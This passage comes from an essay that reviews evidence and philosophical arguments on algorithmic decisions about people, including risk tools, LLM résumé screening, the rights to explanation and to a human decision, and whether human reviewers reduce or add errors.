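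That comparison makes COMPAS look more useful than it is, because predicting that nobody will reoffend is also right 89% of the time. So Lin and colleagues also tested how well each method ranked people by risk. In one dataset, 9% of offenders returned to prison. Participants who had 15 facts about each person but no feedback placed 58% of the reoffenders in the riskier half of their ranking, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An existing assessment tool placed 74% there, and the researchers' own statistical model placed 80%. In another dataset the figures were closer, at 57% for participants, 62% for the tool and 66% for the model. The model ranked people better with 15 facts than with five, but the participants hardly improved. However, they were paid volunteers, and experienced judges might have used the extra facts better.

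An algorithm that predicts better than people may still predict poorly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how accurately anyone could predict life outcomes with excellent data. Its Fragile Families Challenge used an American study that had followed children born around 2000 through interviews, home visits and psychological tests. Participants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, mostly covering the child's life from birth to age nine, and the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They then had to predict six outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades, eviction and whether the main carer lost a job.

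The organisers graded the 160 teams with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the team's squared error) / (squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best teams reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one about the child or household at age nine, did almost as well as the winners and better than many teams. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes, and nearly all the teams predicted poorly for the same families. For eviction, layoffs and job training, these were mostly the families that experienced the event.

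The low R² figures should be interpreted with care. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare across outcomes when 21% of carers lost a job but only 6% of families faced eviction. R² can also be low for rare events even when the predictions are useful. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half have a 10% risk. Someone who knew every family's true risk would have an R² of only about 0.03, yet could direct housing advice to the half with five times the risk. The same knowledge would not justify treating any one family as though its eviction were certain, since 90% of the high-risk half would keep their homes.

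The challenge also didn't compare software with social workers, so it doesn't contradict Meehl. Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability will differ for other outcomes, data and groups. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families to find out why lives are so hard to predict. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, they described the problem as one that human experts and algorithms share.

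The challenge does undermine the case for complexity. Dressel and Farid found that a formula with two features was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. Wang and colleagues report that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found elaborate machine learning only slightly better than its simpler models and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them. If a bank can use a formula that it can explain to applicants and lose little accuracy, an opaque one is hard to defend.

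### Language models that rank applicants

Employers now use language models to read and rank job applications, and researchers have begun to test how well they do it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick the better-qualified candidate from synthetic résumés. Most scored above 0.95 out of 1 when the candidates differed clearly, but many fell below 0.90 when the difference was small. For most models, the most common error was declining to choose when one candidate was better. Larger and newer models did better, so these scores may already be out of date. But a firm with hundreds of thousands of applicants will have many with similar qualifications, and a small error rate among them could deny thousands of qualified people an interview.

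An October 2025 experiment, *You Are Rejected!*, had worse results. It asked nine models to play a human resources manager and assess candidates' completed questionnaires. No model rejected anyone. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate the same "strongly recommend", so their ratings were no use for choosing between applicants, however sensible the written comments.

If employers rely on similar models, an applicant may also face the same mistake at one employer after another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, including when they score résumés against job descriptions, and that this tendency is strong among larger models from the same company. Ten human recruiters may make worse decisions on average than one good model, but they are less likely to all reject the same person for the same bad reason.

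These tests don't establish whether language models choose better employees than recruiters do, because synthetic résumés have no later careers to check. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), which examines how a model weighs the profiles of freelancers on a European marketplace, leaves a systematic comparison with human recruiters to future work. Meehl's result doesn't answer the question either, because his statistical rules came from counting what had happened to earlier people. When a language model is prompted to act as a recruiter, its ratings aren't based on such a count of the employer's own past hires. Until someone compares many of these ratings with how the people turned out, they are closer to the informal opinions of Meehl's clinicians.

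Language models have done well when researchers could compare their predictions with later outcomes. In July 2025, *Large language models predict cognition and education* reported that models using essays written by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive and educational outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to today's pupils. Still, the results suggest that written text contains information missing from tables of survey answers, so it may be possible to predict more accurately than the Fragile Families teams did.

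For repeated predictions of a clear outcome, a tested statistical rule still usually equals or beats a person working from the same facts. This old finding doesn't cover a language model that nobody has tested against outcomes.

### What accuracy cannot settle

An accuracy test can show which of two methods makes fewer mistakes if it is run where people will use them. Epic, a large American health technology company, said its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. Wang and colleagues note that Epic then stopped selling the tool in that form.

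A correct prediction may still lead to a bad decision, because it usually doesn't show whether an action will help someone or how it will change the outcome. For example, tutoring won't help a student who is very likely to drop out because she is moving to another city. Setting a high bail amount because of a predicted risk can make reoffending more likely. One hospital algorithm correctly predicted a low risk of readmission for asthma patients, but their risk was low because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that withheld that care because of the prediction would have endangered them.

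Wang and colleagues use such cases to argue against what they call predictive optimization, in which an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes decisions about them based on the prediction. They examined eight prominent systems for seven flaws, including poorly chosen target variables, data from the wrong population and people gaming the score. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. In their 2023 draft, they called the practice "presumptively illegitimate" and put the burden on developers to show that a system is harmless. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they wrote instead that the practice fails "on its own terms".

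A defender of algorithms can reply that judges and loan officers share several of these flaws. They can't see the future either, and may also mistake an arrest for a crime. Removing the software helps only if its replacement does better, and the evidence since Burgess gives little reason to expect that of unaided intuition. Simple published rules are a more promising alternative. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed formulas a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. An institution that writes such a rule also has to state its goals openly.

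Accuracy doesn't settle what counts as equal treatment, either. Let a tool sort defendants into a high-risk class, of whom 50% reoffend, and a low-risk class, of whom 10% do. These rates hold in two groups of 100 people, so a label means the same whichever group a defendant belongs to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50 people, 25 reoffend | 10 people, 5 reoffend |
| Low risk | 50 people, 5 reoffend | 90 people, 9 reoffend |
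| People who do not reoffend | 70 | 86 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 25 (36%) | 5 (6%) |

A person in group A who will never reoffend is six times as likely to be labelled high-risk as one in group B. Mathematicians have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a tool whose scores mean the same for everyone can't also wrongly label equal shares of each group's non-reoffenders as high-risk. Critics of COMPAS objected to this kind of gap between Black and White defendants, while its defenders pointed out that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Designers could narrow the gap by using a different threshold for each group, but the tool might then treat two people with the same estimated risk differently.

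## What may be wrong with treating people as inputs

Suppose the bank replaces its points table with a model that predicts defaults better than any loan officer could. The bank's records are accurate, and its threshold takes account of the harm to applicants. It still refuses the woman who wants a car loan, and she objects to the way it decided. Philosophers and legal scholars have developed four versions of her objection. Some would no longer apply if the model were better, but others would apply to any model.

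### Judging people by what others did

The bank's prediction about the applicant comes from other people. Earlier borrowers with records like hers tended to default, and she now pays for what they did. Her complaint can take the form of an argument:

1. An institution that makes an important decision about a person owes her a judgement on her own case.
2. A score reflects how other people with the same recorded features behaved.
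3. So an institution that decides by score alone fails to give her what it owes her, even if the score is accurate.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds two possible sources for the first premise. One is Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The other is luck egalitarianism, the view that society should remove the effects of unchosen bad luck as far as possible.

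The usual reply is that loan officers generalise too. An officer may distrust a late payer because other late payers have let him down. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Huq cites, argued that even good judgement often relies on sound generalisations. If generalising wrongs people, so does nearly every human decision. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen held that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. By that standard, a bank that ignores the letter about the payroll failure treats the applicant badly, whether a clerk or a computer handles her application, and it treats her better if its model includes more of her circumstances.

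Benjamin Eidelson proposed a more demanding standard in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). The decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life, if that evidence is relevant and available, and must not judge her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to make them. A lender could meet both conditions with a score that includes the borrower's repayment history. A model or a loan officer would fail the first condition by judging her on her postal code and ignoring five years of loans she had repaid.

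In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. No model that learned from past cases can do this, however many features it has, so Binns gives the task to human reviewers. He accepts that individual justice conflicts with consistency, since two reviewers may treat similar people differently.

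People probably cannot meet this definition either. An officer who excuses the late payment relies on the generalisation that an employer's payroll error reveals little about an employee's reliability. But he can decide that the error is relevant after hearing about it, whereas the designers of a fixed model had to decide beforehand what would count. This advantage shrinks as software becomes able to process letters and other unexpected evidence.

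Statistics raise a separate problem when an institution uses them to decide what someone has already done. Suppose 95% of claimants who fit a certain profile have hidden income, and a benefits agency fines all of them. The honest 5% would have fit the profile whether or not they lied. A payslip from a secret job is better evidence, because it would probably not exist if the claimant were honest. Huq concludes that penalties based on statistical evidence alone don't deter, but he regards this as the state's loss and not as a ground for the individual to object. The individual does seem to have such a ground, because an honest claimant could not have avoided the fine by behaving well. A profile that was right 99% of the time would leave fewer people with this complaint, but they would have just as much reason to make it.

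### A decision that nobody addresses to anyone

Another objection concerns the refusal itself, and appeals to the applicant's dignity:

1. Anyone who exercises serious power over a person should address her as someone who can understand, answer and object.
2. Only a person can address her in this sense.
3. If software refuses her and no employee considers her case, nobody has addressed her.
4. So the bank has failed to respect her, even if its decision was correct.

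Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a related idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. Even though shooting down the plane might have saved more lives than it took, the court held that the state would be treating the people on board as objects and depriving them of their rights. A refused loan is a much smaller matter, but the ruling shows that an objection based on dignity can apply even when a decision is accurate.

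Huq replies that the argument assumes, without evidence, that a human decision-maker shows more respect. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank people in minutes, take a dislike to them and discuss their failings in front of others. A machine is impersonal and doesn't judge anyone's character. He mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that software might spare welfare claimants some of the stigma of applying. He is also wary of the word "dignity", which a 2011 survey found had five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions.

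These examples show that contact with a human doesn't guarantee respect, but respect may still require it. An applicant may feel relieved that no stranger discussed her debts and still be entitled to an answer from somebody at the bank. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) also reject the idea that machines should decide because human judgement is flawed. They argue that this reasoning overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

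Mercy is one such consideration. A loan officer, or more obviously a judge, can spare someone a consequence that the rules allow. Huq points out that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it can't support a right. But when an institution removes everyone who could show mercy, people lose something valuable, even if they had no right to it.

No improvement in the model would satisfy someone who accepts the first two premises. A language model could write the applicant a courteous letter about her circumstances, but the bank would still have refused her without anyone there considering them.

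### Reasons that people can use

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating its teachers, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

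The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses this case in *The Right to Explanation*. She holds that people have a right to something if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, nothing else would protect that interest better, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. She argues that explanations pass this test because they protect what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, to plan one's conduct to satisfy them, and to challenge mistakes. These abilities matter most in institutions that have great power over people who can't realistically avoid them, including private institutions that control important goods.

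People need different explanations for different purposes. To challenge a refusal, a loan applicant needs to know the bank's rule and the reasons for it, such as why the bank deducts points for a late payment. To plan, she needs to know what generally helps borrowers repay, such as staying in a job or reducing debt.

Vredenburgh asks whether evidence of wrongdoing alone would be enough, and answers with the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in his position have no lawyer in the family and would not know how to interpret a "red" score.

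The obvious objection is that a full account of a complex model would be unintelligible to most applicants, a simple one might be useless, and tailoring an explanation to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes high-level descriptions of the rules, with free experts to help people use them. In Robodebt, one of her examples, claimants did not need the department's code to see what was wrong with their debts. They only needed to know that the department had averaged their income. When a model is too complex to describe this way, she suggests building and explaining a simpler one that closely reproduces its outputs. This would often work, but where the two models disagree, the bank would be giving the applicant a reason that had nothing to do with why it refused her.

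Other philosophers doubt that people have a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get people what they want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right. They also see no justification for holding automated decisions to a higher standard than similar areas of science policy.

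In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz dispute the argument from self-advocacy. To be useful, an explanation must be true and open to independent checking. But in some settings decision-makers can't state their criteria in advance and have to discover them, as when a firm hires for an entirely new kind of role. Cordasco and Véliz argue that demanding full, checkable explanations in these settings makes decisions less accurate, whether people or AI systems make them. They would still require such explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Their argument is weaker against the bank, which knows what it wants from a borrower and can write its criteria down.

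Huq also replies that states often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, turns cases away without saying why. He adds that a model does have reasons behind it, which people supplied when they chose its goal, features and data. But these are reasons for having the rule, and an applicant can't use them to challenge a decision unless somebody tells her what they were.

Software can now produce the explanation as well. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada tool for contested unemployment benefits that analyses the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee signs or revises the decision. The stated aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

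A claimant would then receive written reasons, perhaps clearer than those a hurried referee would write. But if the referee signed without thinking the case through, no official would have weighed those reasons. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that institutions should avoid uses of AI that leave people only checking outputs. He thinks people can still explain a decision made with an opaque system, provided the system supported their decision-making and did not largely replace it.

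Better technology could therefore answer much of this objection. An interpretable model would let applicants plan around its rule and point out errors, as long as the institution disclosed the rule and responded to challenges.

### Government that citizens cannot follow

The other objections concern one person at a time. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is concerned with the authority of public institutions over everyone. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways in which people take part in decisions. Officials may remain in charge of such a system, and it doesn't require computers to seize power. His argument is short:

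1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and understanding.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled his argument on one by David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund accepted that a well-informed elite might make better decisions but denied that this gave it the right to rule, because other citizens could not follow or accept its reasons. Danaher thinks algorithms could create the same situation gradually. Officials adopt them because they are fast and accurate, and each useful system they add makes the decision-making process as a whole harder to understand.

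Danaher's example is Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space instead of grouping books with books. This is efficient, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything unless a computer directs them. Danaher says that such a general understanding would not be enough in government. If a tax agency selects citizens for audits, he argues, they need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every line of code. Commercial and official secrecy, opaque machine learning and layers of interacting software all make this difficult. He adds that if only a few programmers could understand the system, algocracy (rule by algorithms) would merely become epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable). MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises a similar argument by Seth Lazar, who holds that people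 must be able to know about governing power and challenge it.

Critics can reply that government was never easy to understand. Huq suggests that a defendant with no legal training may be as baffled by a criminal court as by an algorithm. But the defendant's lawyer can learn the court's rules, explain them and use them to argue the case, which may be impossible with an opaque model.

Danaher himself gives a stronger reply. Understaffed tax agencies can use algorithms to find evasion that would otherwise deprive public services of money. Careful designers may also remove some of the bias in officials' judgement. He rejects simply resisting these systems, because a less comprehensible process might still be fairer and produce better results. Governments still have to weigh the drawback he identifies, and he doubts that they can avoid it entirely.

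Greater accuracy would not reduce this harm, and could even increase it, because officials would have more reason to defer to a system that few people understood. An interpretable model would help people understand the system, but citizens would still need a say in its purpose.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Many people conclude from these objections that everyone should have a right to a human decision. European data protection law includes a version of this right. A recent paper, *The right to human decision*, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the others that have endorsed one.

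Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks a right to human judgement is the wrong right to give people. He points out that people design every model, so some human involvement is always present. The right therefore adds something only if it entitles a person to human judgement after the software has classified her.

Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got help only because one conscientious official looked into the result. Others like her seem clearly entitled to the same attention, and Huq asks what would happen if everyone had that right. He imagines a group of "Elizabeth Taylors", people the software correctly refused, who would appeal too. Officials can't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the people with the most money or knowledge may be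 the most likely to appeal.

With invented numbers, suppose that software refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 40 appeal, and so do 200 of the others. Officials reverse 30 of the 40 wrongful refusals, but they also reverse 40 of the 200 correct ones:

50 − 30 + 40 = 60 errors

Human review has increased the number of mistakes from 50, all of them wrongful refusals, to 60, of which 20 are wrongful refusals and 40 are families wrongly helped. Whether this is worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly refusing a family is twice as bad as wrongly helping one, the total harm falls from 100 (50 × 2) to 80 (20 × 2 + 40). So a human appeal can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy, and Huq's emphasis on overall error rates gives too little weight to this possibility.

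Huq also cites American federal sentencing. In 2005, the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. If a system makes mistakes because its data or features are poor, Huq would rather correct them for everybody than rely on individuals to appeal.

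Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who apply it to a model if, for example, 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default. For Huq, a well-calibrated tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. He leaves its duties on privacy, equality and due process for further work. The right would apply only where machines are suitable, which for him excludes decisions with a moral component and those with too little historical data. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, shares his doubts about requiring a human. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on one most strongly when the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport.

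Huq's proposal would help people who never complain more than a right of appeal would. But a refused applicant can't tell from her letter whether the model was well calibrated, so she would depend on auditors to find out whether her right had been violated. A correction to next year's model would also come too late for someone who needs housing now. And people who accept the dignity argument would still object that nobody had addressed the refusal to her, even if the model was well calibrated.

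### What people say and choose

Many people share these objections. Majorities in Pew's 2018 survey found the personal finance score unacceptable, along with the three other uses of algorithms they were asked about: 56% objected to assessing the risk posed by people up for parole, 57% to screening résumés and 67% to analysing video interviews. Among those who objected to the parole assessment, about a quarter said every person or situation is different and a program would struggle to capture this.

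Binns and colleagues studied such reactions more closely in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), whose title quotes a participant. They talked with 19 people in a laboratory about hypothetical decisions on matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance, then ran two online experiments. They reported, in a line Huq quotes, that some people found "the very idea" of using past data for an important decision unfair. But thinking about automation could also make a decision seem less unjust. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants compared several styles, and the researchers concluded that there may be no single best style.

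Other experiments suggest that much of the dislike comes from a belief that algorithms use worse information than people do. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a person made identical ones. They thought the algorithm relied on less accurate information because it reduced employees to numbers and ignored their qualities and circumstances.

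Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found something similar in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They offered students a free stress assessment by either a doctor or a computer, which they described as equally accurate. Forty percent signed up when a doctor would do the assessment, compared with just over a quarter when a computer would. Across their studies, people worried that a machine would neglect what was unique about them. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the automated care as personalised, or when the machine only supported a doctor's decision.

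A better model could address the concern about missing information, but so could better advertising, since the description alone was enough to change people's minds. Public acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a system treats people as individuals.

People sometimes reject a machine even when it works better. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective model for locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city did so under pressure from residents, went back to human decisions, and found far fewer of the bad pipes.

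In other settings, people sometimes choose the machine. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) describes a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% took the AI. This supports Huq's suspicion that many people don't find a human interviewer more dignified. But human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire, so applicants who chose the AI interviewer were not agreeing to be evaluated by AI.

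## Whether human reviewers catch a system's mistakes

A loan officer who learns that a payroll failure caused an applicant's late payment can correct the software's mistake, but he may also overrule the software when it is right. Whether his review does more good than harm depends on how often he does each.

### When review adds mistakes

Let e be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of these errors and wrongly overrides a share r of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is then

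e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r

The first term counts the errors he misses, and the second counts the errors he adds. Suppose the bank's software is wrong about 5% of applicants, and the loan officer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 4% of its correct decisions. In 1,000 applications:

- The software makes 50 errors, of which he corrects 20 and misses 30.
- The software gets 950 applications right, and he wrongly overrides 38 of them.

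The bank ends up with 68 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 5% to 6.8%. This happens even though the officer is ten times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one, because he sees 19 times as many correct ones.

Review reduces errors only when ed is greater than (1 − e)r, which rearranges to

d / r > (1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19. An officer who corrects 40% of the errors must therefore spoil fewer than about 2.1% of the correct decisions, and one who spoils 4% must correct more than 76% of the errors. When each decision is a yes or no, this means that more than half of his overrides must be right, but in the example only 20 out of 58 are.

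The same officer would have a different effect on better or worse software:

| Software's error rate | Errors in 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Ratio of d to r needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 46 | 99 |
| 5% | 50 | 68 | 19 |
| 10% | 100 | 96 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 152 | 4 |

The reviewer improves the results only if the system is wrong more than about 9% of the time. Below that rate, he introduces more errors than he corrects. If the bank buys more accurate software, he has to be more selective about which decisions he overturns to avoid making the results worse.

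The formula counts all mistakes equally. Review that causes more mistakes than it prevents can still be worthwhile if the ones it prevents are worse than the ones it causes, as in the housing appeals example.

An officer who signs off on everything has a d and an r of zero, so he changes nothing. An officer who overrides at random has an equal d and r, and he does harm whenever the software is right more than half the time. Real reviewers fall between these two and a perfect reviewer, and the software's advice can affect their judgment.

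### How advice changes a reviewer's judgement

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, produces two types of error. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, pilots in highly automated cockpits may rely on automatic warnings and stop looking for trouble themselves. A commission error is acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an invasive test even though the patient's other results show it is unnecessary.

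A loan officer could make both kinds of error, and each reduces d. If he approves a loan without noticing a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm, he makes an omission error. If he refuses the applicant because the screen shows 45, even though her file contains her employer's letter about the payroll failure, he makes a commission error.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if the system is more accurate than they are. This raises r. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a fault or a disease, where a right answer already exists. They have found algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of what people will do, where any method will sometimes be wrong. Lending and bail decisions rely on such predictions, so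 reviewers there may not always defer to the system.

Medical experiments show how experts can make mistakes by following advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants first worked without AI, then two weeks later saw the same images with an AI system's estimates, which were very accurate for about half the images and often far from correct for the rest. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

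With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some DNA tests require at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

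The researchers describe the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. This is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among misleading predictions must have been higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some participants whose first estimate was close to 25% would probably have crossed that threshold on a second look anyway. The AI may therefore not have caused all 38 errors.

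Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common; people made 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But when people had to hurry, the wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 when they didn't.

The study also measured anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a piece of information, such as a machine's suggestion, when forming a judgement. A simple model treats the final estimate F as a weighted average of the person's own estimate I and the AI's advice A:

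F = (1 − w)I + wA

If w is 0, the person ignores the advice, and if it is 1, the person adopts it completely. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a similar model and found a weight of 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the participant's own. With a w of 0.44, a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would settle on about 29%. If the true figure were 20%, the pathologist's estimate would now be on the wrong side of the 25% line, even though the pathologist never adopted the AI's figure.

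A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging is sensible when two equally good judges estimate the same thing independently. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. But participants also moved towards the AI's advice when it was poor, though less strongly. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in an assisted decision is therefore not evidence that they have checked it.

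Reviewers may also show selective adherence, accepting advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. Suppose the loan officer corrects 60% of wrongful refusals in one group of applicants and 20% in another. If both groups have the same number of wrongful refusals, his overall d is still 40%, but he corrects them three times as often in the first group.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite the economist Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky as evidence of such a difference. Judges there overrode assessments of low and moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Judges in counties with larger White populations also followed the tool more. Both patterns widened the racial gap in jailing after the tool's introduction. The first looks like selective adherence, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether stereotypes caused it or judges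 were reacting to other facts about the cases.

Reviewers may follow advice they don't believe. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to the way recommendations can change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, a judge who followed the recommendation can place some of the blame on it.

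Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. The number of released defendants who missed court or committed crimes changed little, so following the recommendations more often did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

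### People and software together

Experiments on this question often compare people who have the software's advice with people who don't. The advice usually helps, but an institution deciding whether to pay for human review also needs to know how well the software would do alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

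Hedges' g allows results to be compared across tasks by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23, a small effect. On this second comparison, g was −0.27 for decisions between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a loan. It was 0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, though there were too few of these tasks to rule out chance.

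Who was better at the start mattered a great deal. When people alone beat the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone beat the people, adding the people made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
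| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the review formula, e was 27% in both tasks. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, so d was at least 63%. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

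Meehl and his successors found that statistical rules usually match or beat experts at making predictions about people. If that holds for a given system, the average result implies that reviewers will make its decisions less accurate, even though they decide better with the system than without it.

The results varied widely around this average, however, and almost all of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and many tasks had little in common with assessing a benefit claim. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the experiments hardly tested other ways of dividing the work. The average also covers only experiments that reported results for AI alone, which leaves out tasks that software can't do without help.

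On average, people did not do significantly better when the AI explained its answer or showed how confident it was, though both are popular remedies.

### Judges who override the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied real decisions by 62 bail judges in 37,855 cases in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. They overrode it in 18% of all cases, so they were not automatically accepting its advice, but 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

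A judge might override the algorithm because he wants to release more people, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake about risk. To set such differences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved by looking at defendants with similar scores whose judges released nearly everyone with such scores. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on defendants being assigned to judges almost at random.

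On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance at choosing when to override it.

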